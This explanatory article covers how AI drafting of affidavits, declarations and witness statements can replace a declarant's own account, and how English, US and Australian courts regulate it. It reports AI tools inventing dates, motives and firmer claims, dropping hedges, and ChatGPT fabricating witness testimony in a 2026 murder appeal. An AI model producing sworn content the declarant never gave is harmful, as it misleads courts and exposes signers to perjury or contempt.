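# How AI can draft sworn statements without replacing the declarant's own account

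## What a sworn statement is and how drafting can change it

A sworn statement, in the broad sense, is a written statement of fact that a person makes on oath or signs under a warning that false statements can be punished. Affidavits, declarations, witness statements and verified complaints all count. Courts use them to decide whether to grant urgent orders, to fix in advance what a witness will say at trial, and sometimes to resolve a dispute without hearing the witness speak. The declarant is the person who signs the statement and whose evidence it states.

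Declarants very often do not write their own sworn statements. Lawyers and police officers have long turned what someone told them into numbered paragraphs for that person to sign, and people now use AI systems such as ChatGPT for the same job. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report by a working group of judges and lawyers on the civil courts of England and Wales, calls it "inevitable" that people without lawyers will produce court documents this way, many without appreciating the risks. One of those risks is that a draft reads well but departs from what the person said.

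### The four documents and what a signature asserts

An affidavit is a statement that the declarant swears in front of someone with authority to take oaths. The declarant can solemnly affirm instead. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32*, part of the rulebook for civil courts in England and Wales, an affidavit opens with the declarant's name and the words "state on oath". It closes with a jurat, a short block signed by the declarant and the person who took the oath, who must be independent of the parties and their lawyers. English courts now require affidavits for only a few purposes, including search orders and freezing injunctions (orders that stop someone from moving assets). For most other purposes, a witness statement is enough.

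In the United States, a declaration lets a person make a formal statement without taking an oath before an official. Congress created the federal version in 1976 in section 1746 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury*. Wherever federal law calls for a sworn document, a person may instead sign and date a statement that ends, in substance, "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct." The declaration has the same force as an affidavit. There are a few exceptions, such as depositions (out-of-court testimony in answer to lawyers' questions) and oaths of office.

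The usual English form is a witness statement, which rule 32.4 of the Ministry of Justice's Civil Procedure Rules defines as a signed written statement of the evidence that the person could give orally. It ends with a statement of truth, which under *Practice Direction 22* begins, "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true." In the next sentence, the witness acknowledges that a false statement made without an honest belief in its truth can lead to proceedings for contempt of court. The court may refuse to admit the evidence under *Part 22* if the witness leaves off the statement of truth.

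A complaint opens an American lawsuit and sets out the plaintiff's allegations. In a verified complaint, the plaintiff also signs a statement that the facts in it are true, and the section 1746 wording can be used for that too. The nearest English equivalent is a statement of case that ends with a statement of truth, which a party may use as evidence at hearings before trial. A lawyer may sign the statement of truth for the client. The signature then refers to the client's belief, not the lawyer's, and the court takes it as confirmation that the lawyer explained to the client what the signature meant and the possible consequences if the client's belief was not honest.

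An American declarant asserts that the contents of the statement are true and correct, while an English witness asserts a belief that they are. Either signature covers the whole document, and neither wording distinguishes the signer's own sentences from those a drafter supplied.

The penalties differ too. In the United States, the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived page of guidance for federal prosecutors, notes that both of the main federal perjury statutes refer expressly to section 1746, so prosecutors can charge a false declaration as perjury even though nobody swore an oath. In England and Wales, the sanction attached to a statement of truth is contempt of court. It applies to anyone who "makes or causes to be made" a false statement without an honest belief in its truth, which can include the person who drafted it. According to barristers at Albion Chambers, nobody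 can bring contempt proceedings over a knowingly false affidavit or verified document without the court's permission.

The honest-belief test allows for many mistakes. Someone who reads an AI draft, misses a wrong date and sincerely believes the draft is right has probably not committed contempt. It would be harder for someone who never read the draft to claim any belief about it. For most declarants, a bad draft is more likely to weaken their evidence than to put them in contempt.

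### Why the exact words matter

At an English trial, a witness statement normally replaces evidence in chief, the testimony a witness gives for her own side before the other side questions her. She can add to the statement only with the court's permission and for good reason. The opposing lawyer may cross-examine her on any part of it, even a part nobody mentioned in court, so she may have to start by defending a phrase she didn't choose.

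Hearings before trial carry the opposite danger. Under Part 32, written evidence is the norm there, and a party needs permission to cross-examine the person who gave it. When a judge is deciding whether to order that someone be let back into her home, her written statement may be the only evidence the judge has from her, and if it is wrong, there may be no occasion to find out. American trials still depend mainly on live testimony, so declarations are used mostly in motions, which are requests that a judge decides before trial, often without witnesses.

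Concern that drafting distorts witness statements predates AI. The Witness Evidence Working Group's *Factual Witness Evidence in Trials Before the Business & Property Courts* grew out of a feeling among English commercial judges that witness statements often failed to give them the best evidence. The group, mostly judges and practising lawyers, described how a witness's first, nuanced account "may be beefed up" over many drafts into something simpler and firmer. Two statements can then appear to contradict each other flatly, although the witnesses turn out at trial to have had only slightly different views of the same event. The group also thought that retelling events through successive drafts may corrupt the witness's memory, making the last version less reliable than the first. These are experienced people's impressions, backed by a survey with 932 respondents, and they do not measure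 how often statements go wrong. Still, the group was describing its own profession's work, done with time and money to spend on it.

### How a language model drafts

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, based on the request and the text so far. Further training makes it better at following instructions, but it still writes the same way.

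Many affidavits contain sentences that begin with "On" and a date, followed by "at approximately" and a time. If a user asks for an affidavit and supplies an account with no date, the model is therefore likely to add one. Similarly, it tends to use a firm verb where the declarant was unsure, or to add a reason for what the other side did. The model may instead leave a blank, particularly if told to, but nothing in the prediction step checks whether the declarant said what the model writes.

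Even a narrow request can change what a text claims. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three models used feedback from a human expert to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. An edit meant to fix only surface errors removed "perhaps" from one student's conclusion that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." It also reversed the student's reasoning, changing a claim that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks into a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, and the models had the expert's comments, which may account for some of the material they added. Across the whole set, the models' revisions changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did, and the shifts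 were large even when the models were instructed to make minimal edits.

A sworn statement is closer to a story about something that happened than to an essay that makes an argument. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) examined how three models, all current in early 2026, rewrote 300 first-person narratives under three different instructions. When asked to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the models used phrases such as "I saw" and "I walked" and words like "because" less often than the originals did, and used abstract nouns and hindsight ("looking back") more often. These changes were small to moderate, but they matter for testimony because "I saw" can show a court how the witness knows something, and "because" can show which facts she reasoned from. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes across the study's 13 main measures of style by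 about a third on average, though on one measure the loss of "I saw" and similar action verbs nearly disappeared.

In the same study, however, the rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall content, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a similarity measure that gave unrelated texts 0.22. In one of the printed examples, the model also kept the writer's "I think". This is some reassurance that the model did not invent content wholesale, but less reassurance that it kept hedges, the words that show how sure or exact a speaker is. Removing one "maybe" would probably hardly change the score for a whole story, even though that word can be the point in dispute in a sworn statement.

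But AI does sometimes invent testimony outright. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that in a murder appeal before New Mexico's highest court in 2026, the defence lawyer's brief contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. He said he had used it to summarise the trial, according to The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026), and the court held him in contempt. Although a brief is a lawyer's argument and not a sworn statement, condensing what witnesses had said is close to what a drafter of sworn statements does.

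Slant can also come from the person giving the instructions. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an English police officer who gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the "most impactful" statement possible, to achieve the highest sentence. The result drew on things the victim had said, but the appeal judges found that it read like advocacy. A tenant who types "make this strong for the judge" is asking for something similar, without meaning to distort the account.

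### The tenant and the lock

An invented example makes the separate faults easier to see. A tenant comes home and cannot get into her flat. She tells a drafting tool what happened, and this is her original account, the first recorded form of what she said before any draft existed:

> I got home around six, maybe a bit later. My key didn't work. It worked that morning, so I think they changed the lock that day. Dana next door said she saw a man with a drill. My pills were inside. He'd texted me about the rent before.

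The tool produces this draft for her signature, a sentence written for the example to contain several common faults at once:

> On 3 March 2026, at approximately 6:00 p.m., I returned home to find that my landlord had changed the locks, knowingly depriving me of essential medication.

It sounds like an affidavit. It is also shorter than what she said, and a busy person might well sign it with some relief. Set against the account, it goes wrong in these ways:

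| Kind of error | What the tenant said | What the draft has |
|---|---|---|
| Invented date | No date | "On 3 March 2026" |
| Lost hedge | "around six, maybe a bit later" | "at approximately 6:00 p.m." |
| Inference stated as fact | "I think they changed the lock that day" | "to find that my landlord had changed the locks" |
| Actor added | "they" | "my landlord" |
| Motive added | Nothing about what anyone knew or intended | "knowingly depriving me" |
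| Adjective added | "My pills" | "essential medication" |
| Witness dropped | Dana, who said she saw a man with a drill | Nothing |

Some of these changes are subtle. "Approximately" keeps part of her uncertainty about the time, but she said six or later, and "approximately 6:00" could as easily mean 5:50. The draft also turns one lock into "locks". When she got home, she found that her key did not work, and she inferred the rest from the fact that it had worked that morning. The draft keeps her conclusion but leaves out everything that supported it, including that fact and Dana.

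The additions may all be true, but the tenant didn't say them. The date may have been 3 March, and the landlord may have known about the pills and changed the lock anyway. The tenant's lawyer can argue that from the rent messages and Dana's evidence. But if the landlord's lawyer asks the tenant how she knows what the landlord knew, she has no answer. Admitting she was unsure of the time would have done her no harm, but having to withdraw a confident claim about his state of mind under questioning might cast doubt on what she did see.

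Several designs for drafting tools address these faults, each at a different point. Taking the account before drafting lets the tenant tell the whole story before the tool proposes any wording, so it cannot suggest "my landlord" or "knowingly" while she is telling it. Keeping hedges carries "maybe a bit later" and "I think" into the draft at the strength she gave them. Keeping the source of belief records how she came to hold each fact: she tried the key herself, she heard about the drill from Dana, and she inferred the change of lock. A placeholder, such as "[date]", marks a missing detail until she can supply it. Provenance labels mark where each sentence came from, and would show that nothing in her account supports "knowingly depriving me". A comparison view sets the account beside the draft and shows what the tool added, altered or dropped, so she could see that the draft no longer mentions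 Dana. A read-back takes her through the draft, aloud or on screen, while she can still say that she never called the pills essential. Keeping the original account allows the statement to be checked against her first words if someone later disputes it.

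## What makes an account the declarant's own

Courts want a sworn statement to be the declarant's own account. That can mean her wording, the facts she asserts, or her uninfluenced recollection, which is what she would have remembered and said if nobody had suggested anything to her. A draft can keep one of these and lose another, as the tenant's account of the lock shows.

Here is a draft that keeps her facts and loses her wording:

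> I returned to the property around 6 p.m., possibly a little later, and my key would not work in the lock.

She would probably never say "operate the lock", but she has nothing to correct. Now the reverse:

> My key didn't work. It worked that morning. They changed the lock that day. Dana next door saw a man with a drill.

Every word of that is the declarant's. The drafter only deleted "so I think" and "said she", but the declarant now states as fact that someone changed the lock that day and vouches for something only Dana claims to have seen.

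A drafting tool can damage a declarant's recollection before any draft exists. Suppose the tool asks a tenant, "What time did your landlord change the lock?" and she types, "He changed it some time that day." A draft that copied her answer exactly would keep her wording and the fact she asserted, but the idea that the landlord did it came from the question. By the time she signed, she might sincerely believe it. Comparing the draft with her answer would not reveal the problem, so a reviewer would also need to see the question.

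A reader can check the statement's wording and facts against the original account, but checking recollection requires a record of how the tool or lawyer obtained that account. Neither check guarantees that the statement is true, because even before anyone questions her, the tenant could be honestly mistaken about the time.

### The basic English rule and its troubles

Paragraph 18.1 of Practice Direction 32 requires a witness statement in the civil courts of England and Wales to be in the witness's own words "if practicable". Paragraph 4.1 applies the same test to affidavits. The barrister Kershaw (2012) points out in *In your own words* that "own words" concerns the witness's choice of words within their language, since the statement must "in any event" be in that language. "If practicable" leaves room for a drafter's phrasing. Paragraph 18.1 also requires the statement to describe the process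 used to prepare it, for example face to face or over the telephone.

By 2019 many English commercial lawyers thought that the own-words rule was not working. Nearly all respondents to the Witness Evidence Working Group's survey were barristers or solicitors. Only 6% of respondents said that witness statements fully achieved the aim of producing the best possible evidence, while 48% said they substantially did and 45% said partly or not at all. Of the three-quarters who gave reasons for the shortfall, 55% said that statements failed to reflect the witnesses' own evidence and 73% complained of legal argument.

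The group gave several explanations. Witnesses often sign an "aspirational" version of what they can recall, firmer than anything they would say in court. Junior solicitors may write the first drafts with little idea of how a judge will use them. Hardly any practising lawyers had tried commercial cases under the older system, in which witnesses gave their evidence in chief orally, so lawyers had lost their sense of what a witness would say in answer to a proper question.

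In its 2020 follow-up report, the Witness Evidence Working Group described another problem, which can arise even when all the facts are right. A witness goes through the emails in the case with her lawyers, who build a detailed narrative from them that she honestly believes. She then signs it as her own testimony, although it reports what the documents show, and the other side cross-examines her on it as though she remembered it. An AI tool could create the same problem for the tenant if she uploaded her text messages and tenancy agreement along with her story.

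The group did not think lawyers were doing this in bad faith. It said the problem arose in well-funded business cases with many documents, and that the commercial judges did not see it in their other High Court work. Its findings are therefore a poor guide to how often tenants' statements have this problem, but they explain how honest people can produce a statement that isn't really the witness's.

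### Practice Direction 57AC

The remedy was the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AC*, which covers trial witness statements signed on or after 6 April 2021 in the Business and Property Courts, the part of the High Court that hears commercial and property disputes. It does not cover affidavits or statements for hearings before trial, so it would not apply to an urgent application by the tenant to get back into her flat. Its appendix, the Statement of Best Practice, is still worth knowing in detail because it sets out a procedure for producing a witness's own account.

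The lawyer explains to the witness what a statement is for before showing her any draft and, if possible, before taking any evidence from her. The lawyer then interviews her, mostly with open questions, and makes a full, dated record, which the firm keeps. After that, the lawyer may help with the statement's structure, layout and scope, and may take primary responsibility for writing it, but under paragraph 3.13 the content must come only from the interview record. If something is missing, the lawyer puts a non-leading question in the draft for the witness to answer in her own words. The lawyer should not write a proposed answer for her to approve, amend or reject.

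The Practice Direction predates ChatGPT and does not mention AI, but a tool that followed paragraph 3.13 would have avoided most of the faults in the tenant's draft, because nothing in her account supports "3 March", "my landlord" or "knowingly". A tool that displays a suggested sentence with buttons to accept or edit it does what lawyers should avoid under that paragraph. The paragraph would not have helped Dana, however, because it limits what a drafter can add but not what they can leave out. Omissions fall under a separate instruction that statements should be concise "without omitting anything of significance".

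The witness signs a confirmation that the statement sets out only her personal knowledge and recollection, in her own words, and that nobody encouraged her to include anything that was not her own account. The lawyer signs a certificate that they have explained the rules to her and believe the statement complies. A litigant without a lawyer does not need the certificate, but if they prepare a statement by questioning a witness, under the appendix they should keep a full record of the questions and answers. For a statement prepared with a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be a record of the whole conversation.

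A witness confirms that the words in her statement are hers, though a lawyer may have written most of them. The best way to reconcile the two is a test that the Witness Evidence Working Group proposed in 2019, which allows a drafter to revise the witness's words for brevity and clarity but not to change their meaning or emphasis. Emphasis matters because a drafter can leave every fact unchanged and still make one of them seem like the main point.

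### Why recollection gets special protection

The appendix describes, for witnesses and lawyers, how courts regard memory. They see it as "fluid and malleable" rather than as a fixed record that slowly fades, and accept that outside influences can alter it without the person noticing. The judgment most often cited for this view is Gestmin v Credit Suisse, a 2013 Commercial Court case. In it, Mr Justice Leggatt warned that a vivid or confident memory is not necessarily accurate. He also warned that preparing a witness statement, often with a lawyer drafting and the witness rereading documents, can interfere with what the witness remembers.

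If that is right, asking the tenant at the end whether the draft is true cannot fix every fault, because she may not recognize that a memory came from an earlier draft. This is why the appendix calls for as few drafts as practicable.

A majority of the Witness Evidence Working Group wanted each statement to list the documents the witness had looked at while preparing it, so that the judge would know what might have shaped her evidence. The group recorded in 2020 that a substantial minority objected that the list would add cost in every case for the sake of the few that reach trial, and that an old document can bring back a real memory that goes beyond what the document contains. The majority prevailed, but the minority had a point about memory. If the tenant looks up her rent messages and remembers something else about that week, the new detail may be entirely hers, but the judge still needs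 to know that she looked at the messages.

### Why courts have struggled to enforce the rules

In the working group's late 2018 survey, 64% of respondents said that courts did not enforce the existing rules on witness statements, and 63% said that lawyers did not follow them. One respondent wrote that failure to follow them "is barely even commented on, never mind punished". Under Practice Direction 57AC, a court can respond to a breach by striking out all or part of the statement, ordering a new draft, making the party pay costs, or having the witness give some or all of her evidence orally. Courts already had most of these powers in some form, and the reasons they seldom used them remain.

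The main reason is that over-drafting is hard to detect. A judge can tell from the page that a statement is too long or full of argument, but whether it reflects the witness's own evidence usually becomes clear only after the trial, as the Witness Evidence Working Group acknowledged. Even if a witness departs from her statement under questioning, that does not prove anyone drafted it improperly, and a separate hearing to find out would usually not be worth holding. Over-drafting does occasionally come to light. According to *Truth Matters*, a briefing by the barristers' chambers 3PB, it emerged in Assi v Dina Foods (2005) that the claimant had drafted his own witnesses' statements and directed their content.

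The interview record would settle many of these doubts, but the other side does not normally see it. The appendix leaves it protected by legal privilege, the rule that keeps a lawyer's preparation for a case confidential. Survey respondents overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to make lawyers hand over their notes and drafts. The certificate partly makes up for the missing record by putting a named solicitor's reputation behind the statement and giving that solicitor a reason to refuse a client who wants the evidence improved. The law firm Laytons, in *Trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts*, called the aim of the new rules commendable but did not expect them to simplify the process.

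### What happens when an official writes the statement

Research on police statements provides firmer evidence than lawyers' impressions because researchers can compare the written statement with a recording of the interview. In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for 15 interviews with real witnesses and victims in England and Wales, ten of them about thefts. In each case the officer had handwritten a statement, and the witness had signed it as accurate. One researcher compared each statement with its recording detail by detail, marking what matched, what the officer left out, what the officer got wrong, and what appeared in the statement although the witness never mentioned it, which the team called intrusions. A second coder repeated the work for four of the interviews and agreed almost completely.

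All 15 statements contained errors. The share of details that matched ran from 19% in the worst case to 87% in the best. Added together, the team's counts come to 3,572 details:

| What happened to the detail | Number | Share of all details |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the statement | 520 | 15% |
| Added, though the witness never mentioned it | 252 | 7% |
| Written down incorrectly | 209 | 6% |

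One statement accounts for 105 of the additions, so the total makes them look more common than they were in most statements. Still, 13 of the 15 had at least one.

A witness's "few of the lads" became a "gang of youths" in the written statement. One officer left out "I didn't actually see any damage". Another added "There were no obstructions to my view", which a court would want to hear but the witness had not said. One witness who couldn't hear what people were saying signed a statement that recounted the conversation.

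The sample was small, and the interviews come from an evaluation of police training published in 2001, although the researchers argue that practice has barely changed since. Their method also counts every omission as an error, even though a good statement should leave some things out. They attribute part of the problem to mental load, because the officers were listening, thinking up questions and writing at nearly the same time. An AI system working from a full transcript doesn't have that problem. But the researchers also suspected that officers edited accounts to fit their idea of "a good statement", and a language model trained on thousands of finished affidavits could easily do the same.

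Milne and colleagues also review earlier studies with similar findings. In an experiment with mock witnesses, statements that interviewers wrote right after the interview contained about two-thirds of what the witnesses had reported. In 20 real American interviews with children, the interviewers' supposedly verbatim notes left out a quarter of the details relevant to the investigation.

Interviews with suspects also show where added material comes from. Jonsson and Linell (1991), in *Story generations*, compared police interrogations about fraud, theft and shoplifting with the written reports that followed, treating the report as a new story made out of a dialogue. A Swedish thesis, *On being heard in court trials and police interrogations*, drew on 30 recorded interrogations in similar cases and found that the reports could pass for the suspects' own stories, though a considerable part of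 the information had come from the police. Van Charldorp, in *What happened?*, examined 11 interrogations and found the written versions more factual, more precise and more intentional than the spoken ones. The drafter of the tenant's statement similarly added intention with the word "knowingly", but attributed it to the tenant's opponent.

### Hard cases

Some edits are easy to judge once the drafter separates wording, facts and recollection. Suppose the tenant had given her account aloud and said, "Um, around six, maybe a bit later." Deleting "um" changes only her wording, but "maybe" has to stay because it is part of what she asserts. A long hesitation before an answer is harder to judge. It might mean doubt or just distraction, so a drafter who thinks it matters should ask her.

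Putting events in date order is normal, and Practice Direction 32 describes it as usually convenient. Moving the working key in the morning ahead of the tenant's return at six would be harmless. The rent messages need more care because she mentioned them last and said only that they came "before". If a drafter puts them immediately ahead of the lock, the two sentences begin to look like cause and effect, and the reader infers a motive that she never alleged. A drafter using date order is also tempted to invent a date for anything that lacks one.

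Slang can be ambiguous. If the tenant had said that the landlord was "kicking off" about the rent, she might have meant that he complained, shouted or threatened her. An AI that changes this to "He became aggressive" chooses a meaning for her. It is safer to keep her phrase, ask what he did, and add her answer. Kershaw notes that ordinary words can cause the same problem when a witness uses one in her own sense. The tenant's "they" may mean the landlord and a locksmith, or that she does not know who it was.

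Suppose that in a second interview a week later she says "it was half six, because the news was on". A merged draft that says "at 6:30 p.m." matches her latest words but leaves out that her first answer was vaguer. The later answer could be better, because the television gave her something to fix the time by, or worse, because she had talked the evening over with Dana in between. A drafter can't tell which. A fair draft would give both answers and her reason for the change, and the drafter would keep both interview records with their dates.

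The most disputed case is the phrase that a lawyer offers and the witness adopts. The lawyer says, "So you were locked out?" and the tenant says, "Yes, locked out." Practice Direction 57AC's definition of a leading question covers both putting words into a witness's mouth and putting information into her mind. "Locked out" is mostly a matter of words, a short label for what the tenant had already described. If the lawyer had offered "deliberately locked out" and she had agreed, the phrase would have added information about someone else's intention that she did not have. Agreeing to either phrase means that she asserts it, but does not make it something she remembers. One practical test is whether she could explain the phrase in court from what she saw, heard or did. She could do that for "locked out", but could support "deliberately" only by argument.

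### Structure without facts

Most people can't produce an orderly statement by themselves that includes the important facts and leaves out irrelevant ones. This is a serious objection to requiring a statement in the declarant's own words. The continuous account a court reads usually began as an interview. In 1992 two barristers, Heaton-Armstrong and Wolchover, quoted by Milne and colleagues, complained that officers kept up a "fiction" that statements were "the product of straight dictation". Even the Witness Evidence Working Group, which was trying to restrain lawyers, thought their help with statements "useful if not essential". On this view, insisting on the declarant's own words either penalises people who tell stories badly or encourages everyone to pretend that the words are the declarant's.

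A drafter can supply structure without supplying facts. For the tenant, a tool could offer plain headings such as "Getting home", "The lock", "What other people told me" and "What was inside", and place her own sentences under them. It could also ask whether she has anything to add about the lock. Neither the headings nor the question would suggest facts to her, and a judge would find the result far easier to use than her original paragraph. Paragraph 3.13 likewise allows help with structure but limits content to the record.

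The reply is mostly right, but structure is never completely neutral. Under a heading that reads "What the landlord knew", the tenant may feel obliged to come up with an answer she does not have. Deciding what is relevant also means deciding what to omit, which is how Dana was left out. A drafter who supplies the structure should therefore show the tenant what did not fit and let her put it back.

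## When courts treat AI help as changing the evidence

A declarant can use AI to produce a faithful statement and still break a court's rules. Courts have begun to regulate AI use in evidence directly, and their rules differ. The Supreme Court of New South Wales bans AI-generated content from sworn statements. Some American judges accept it but require whoever files the document to identify what the AI wrote. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on civil procedure, wants witnesses to declare that AI did not affect the substance of their statements.

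### The ban in New South Wales

Since 3 February 2025, the New South Wales Supreme Court has barred the use of generative AI to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references. The rule is Practice Note SC Gen 23, published as *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* in the NSW Government Gazette (2025). According to Mondaq's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice*, the ban also covers anything else meant to reflect a witness's evidence or opinion, and other material that a party tenders in evidence or uses in cross-examination. The court wants to prevent AI from embellishing or diluting a witness's evidence.

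Declarants must address AI even if they never used it. By Lawyers, an Australian legal publisher, notes that every affidavit, witness statement and character reference must state that AI was not used to generate its content. Neilson (2024) reported in *'Not a substitute'* that lawyers who break the ban risk contempt proceedings and losing the evidence. Some firms had built their own AI models and hoped for an exemption, but Chief Justice Andrew Bell said the ban would apply to those models too.

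A party can ask the court's permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit to a witness statement only in exceptional cases, and must give detailed information about the proposed use. An expert witness also needs permission before using AI to draft any part of a report. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions if the author verifies the citations. A lawyer in Sydney could therefore use AI to help write the argument that a landlord acted unlawfully, but not the tenant's account of finding that her key didn't work.

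Other courts in the state have followed. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the latter in effect since 12 January 2026, both adopt SC Gen 23 and any later amendments. The Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* separately bans using AI to generate the content of evidence. It also forbids entering certain restricted material into an AI program, including documents produced under subpoena, which limits what a declarant could upload with her account. Not all of Australia is this strict. *AI in the Courtroom* describes the country's approach as divided between New South Wales and Victoria, so a declarant needs to know which state's court will receive her statement.

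The scope of the New South Wales ban depends on what counts as "generating" content. If AI changed "My key didn't work" to "my key would not work in the lock", it would probably have generated content, even though the tenant would agree with every word. It would be easier to argue that a tool had generated nothing if it only pointed out that she had given no date.

### Identifying what the AI wrote

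On 15 May 2025 José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, issued an order on generative AI for every case assigned to him. The order, which the Civil Justice Council reproduced in its interim report, covers any "complaint, answer, motion, brief, or other paper filed with the Court" by lawyers or people representing themselves. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare one of these must say so, identify precisely which portions contain generated content, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the case record.

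The Northern District of Texas has a much narrower rule. Its local civil rules, dated 3 September 2024, require a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose that fact on the first page under a set heading. The filing party has to identify the AI-written parts only if the judge asks.

Judge Arteaga's order covers verified complaints. His list does not name declarations, but "other paper" seems broad enough to include them. The Texas rule mentions only briefs, so as worded it would let a party file an AI-written declaration without disclosing that, although the brief it supported would need a notice on its front page. Disclosure seems more important for the declaration, since a judge can check a brief's legal citations without the author's help.

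Even under the Pennsylvania order, a judge would learn only part of what she needs to know about the tenant's draft. The whole sentence about 3 March would count as AI-generated, and nothing would show which parts came from the tenant ("I returned home") and which didn't ("knowingly"). The judge also wouldn't learn that the tool had left out Dana, because an omission is not a portion that anyone can identify. The certificate covers citations, and nobody has to certify that the AI's sentences match what the declarant said. The order would still give the landlord's lawyer a good idea of where to start asking questions.

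### The first English proposal

In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council proposed a declaration for witness statements used at trial, both those under Practice Direction 57AC and those in the other civil courts. The lawyer would declare that AI had not been used to generate the statement's content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". For a statement used at an earlier hearing, such as the tenant's urgent application to get back into her flat, naming the lawyer who took professional responsibility for it would be enough. The same would apply to statements of case and to skeleton arguments, the written outlines of argument that English lawyers give the judge.

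No declaration would be necessary for what the Council called "administrative uses", such as transcription, formatting, accessibility software and correcting spelling or grammar. But the Council was not entirely consistent about grammar. When discussing Practice Direction 57AC, it thought a lawyer who used AI to improve a statement's grammar or find a better way of putting something would appear to be going too far. Grammar correction is hard to classify because an AI system asked to do it may do much more, like the models that removed a student's "perhaps" while fixing surface errors.

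### Godwin v Godwin

On 14 April 2026, the day the consultation closed, a two-day hearing began in the High Court in Leeds at which two witnesses had to explain what ChatGPT had done to their statements. In *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin*, Judge Klein (2026) had to decide what should happen to the body of Michael Godwin, who had died the previous November at 95. His two surviving sons, neither of whom had a lawyer, could not agree. Jason, the defendant, had reserved a plot in a village cemetery in northern France where his father had once asked to be buried.

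An earlier order in the case required the trial statements to comply with Practice Direction 57AC and warned that the court might exclude a statement that didn't, or give it less weight. Jason and his former wife, who gave evidence for him, both disclosed in their statements that they had received limited help with grammar, spelling and "presentation" from a "digital assistant" (ChatGPT). Each claimed to have written a first draft and uploaded it, and said that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged a single word.

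The judge was not persuaded. In the passage reprinted in Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, he said neither witness had a good reason to use ChatGPT. Both seemed to him sophisticated people who could have used a word processor's spelling and grammar checker, and the earlier order had already told them in detail how to structure a statement. He also wondered about the phrase "digital assistant", which people do not normally use for an AI tool in conversation. Jason could not satisfactorily explain his choice of words. The judge thought ChatGPT might have supplied the phrase, or Jason might have been trying to obscure his use of AI.

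Nobody gave the judge the first drafts, so he could not compare them with the signed statements to test the claim that no words had changed. That claim is surprising, since correcting someone's grammar usually means changing some words. Without the drafts, he could not be sure that either statement was in the witness's own words.

The judge did not exclude the statements, but he said that his doubts reinforced his decision to approach Jason's evidence "cautiously" and required him to treat the former wife's evidence in the same way. His doubts about ChatGPT were therefore only one of his reasons for caution about Jason, and he was cautious about the other brother's evidence too. They seem to have mattered more for the former wife's evidence. Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026) describes the judge as giving the statements less weight, which is a fair reading, though he did not say how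 much less. He directed that the father be buried in England, and nothing in his discussion of AI suggests that the use of ChatGPT decided the outcome.

The two witnesses lost credibility because they could not show that ChatGPT hadn't changed their evidence, although the judge did not find that it had. The question arose only because they had mentioned the tool, so a witness who said nothing about AI might have avoided it.

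### From "rephrasing" to "influenced"

The Council published an update on the consultation on 30 June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *AI believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*. Most respondents agreed that lawyers' existing duties were enough for pleadings and legal argument, but they disagreed about witness statements. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* quotes the working group on the fear that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that were not immediately apparent. The group said many of these concerns were not new, and asked whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination already dealt with them. It had not yet decided whether a declaration would help the courts or just complicate matters. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses'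 use of AI* reports that the Council would keep looking for "proportionate transparency" in trial statements.

The final report, which the Council issued on 29 October 2026, went further than the February proposal. It recommends that a witness of fact (someone who testifies about what happened, as opposed to an expert) declare that AI used in preparing her statement "has not generated or influenced its substantive content". Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) gives the definitions of both verbs:

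- To *generate* substantive content means "the production or modification of substantive content by an AI tool", whether anyone intended it or not.
- To *influence* substantive content means to use AI in a way that writes none of it but still "affects its selection, analysis, development or evaluation".

The recommendation also changes who makes the declaration, from the lawyer in the February proposal to the witness, who would need her lawyers to tell her what software they used and what it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) says that the duty would apply whether or not the party has a lawyer. It would not apply to statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves for procedural or interim purposes. The recommendation, as Lewis Silkin quotes it, refers to a witness statement and is not limited to trials, so it appears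 to cover the tenant's statement for her urgent application, which the February proposal would not have covered.

The proposed declaration about AI use would not cover statements of case, though lawyers would still have to take responsibility for them. This leaves an odd gap, because a statement of case can also serve as evidence before trial. The tenant's lawyer could use AI to draft the paragraph about the lock in her claim without declaring it, but if the same AI-drafted paragraph appeared in her witness statement, the declaration could not be signed.

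The Council chose to look at effects because it did not want to define AI or list forbidden tools. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the working group as focusing on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) gives two reasons: a technical definition would soon be out of date, and respondents had warned of expensive side disputes over whether a particular program counted as AI. Under this approach, nobody needs permission to use AI and a witness does not have to list her tools.

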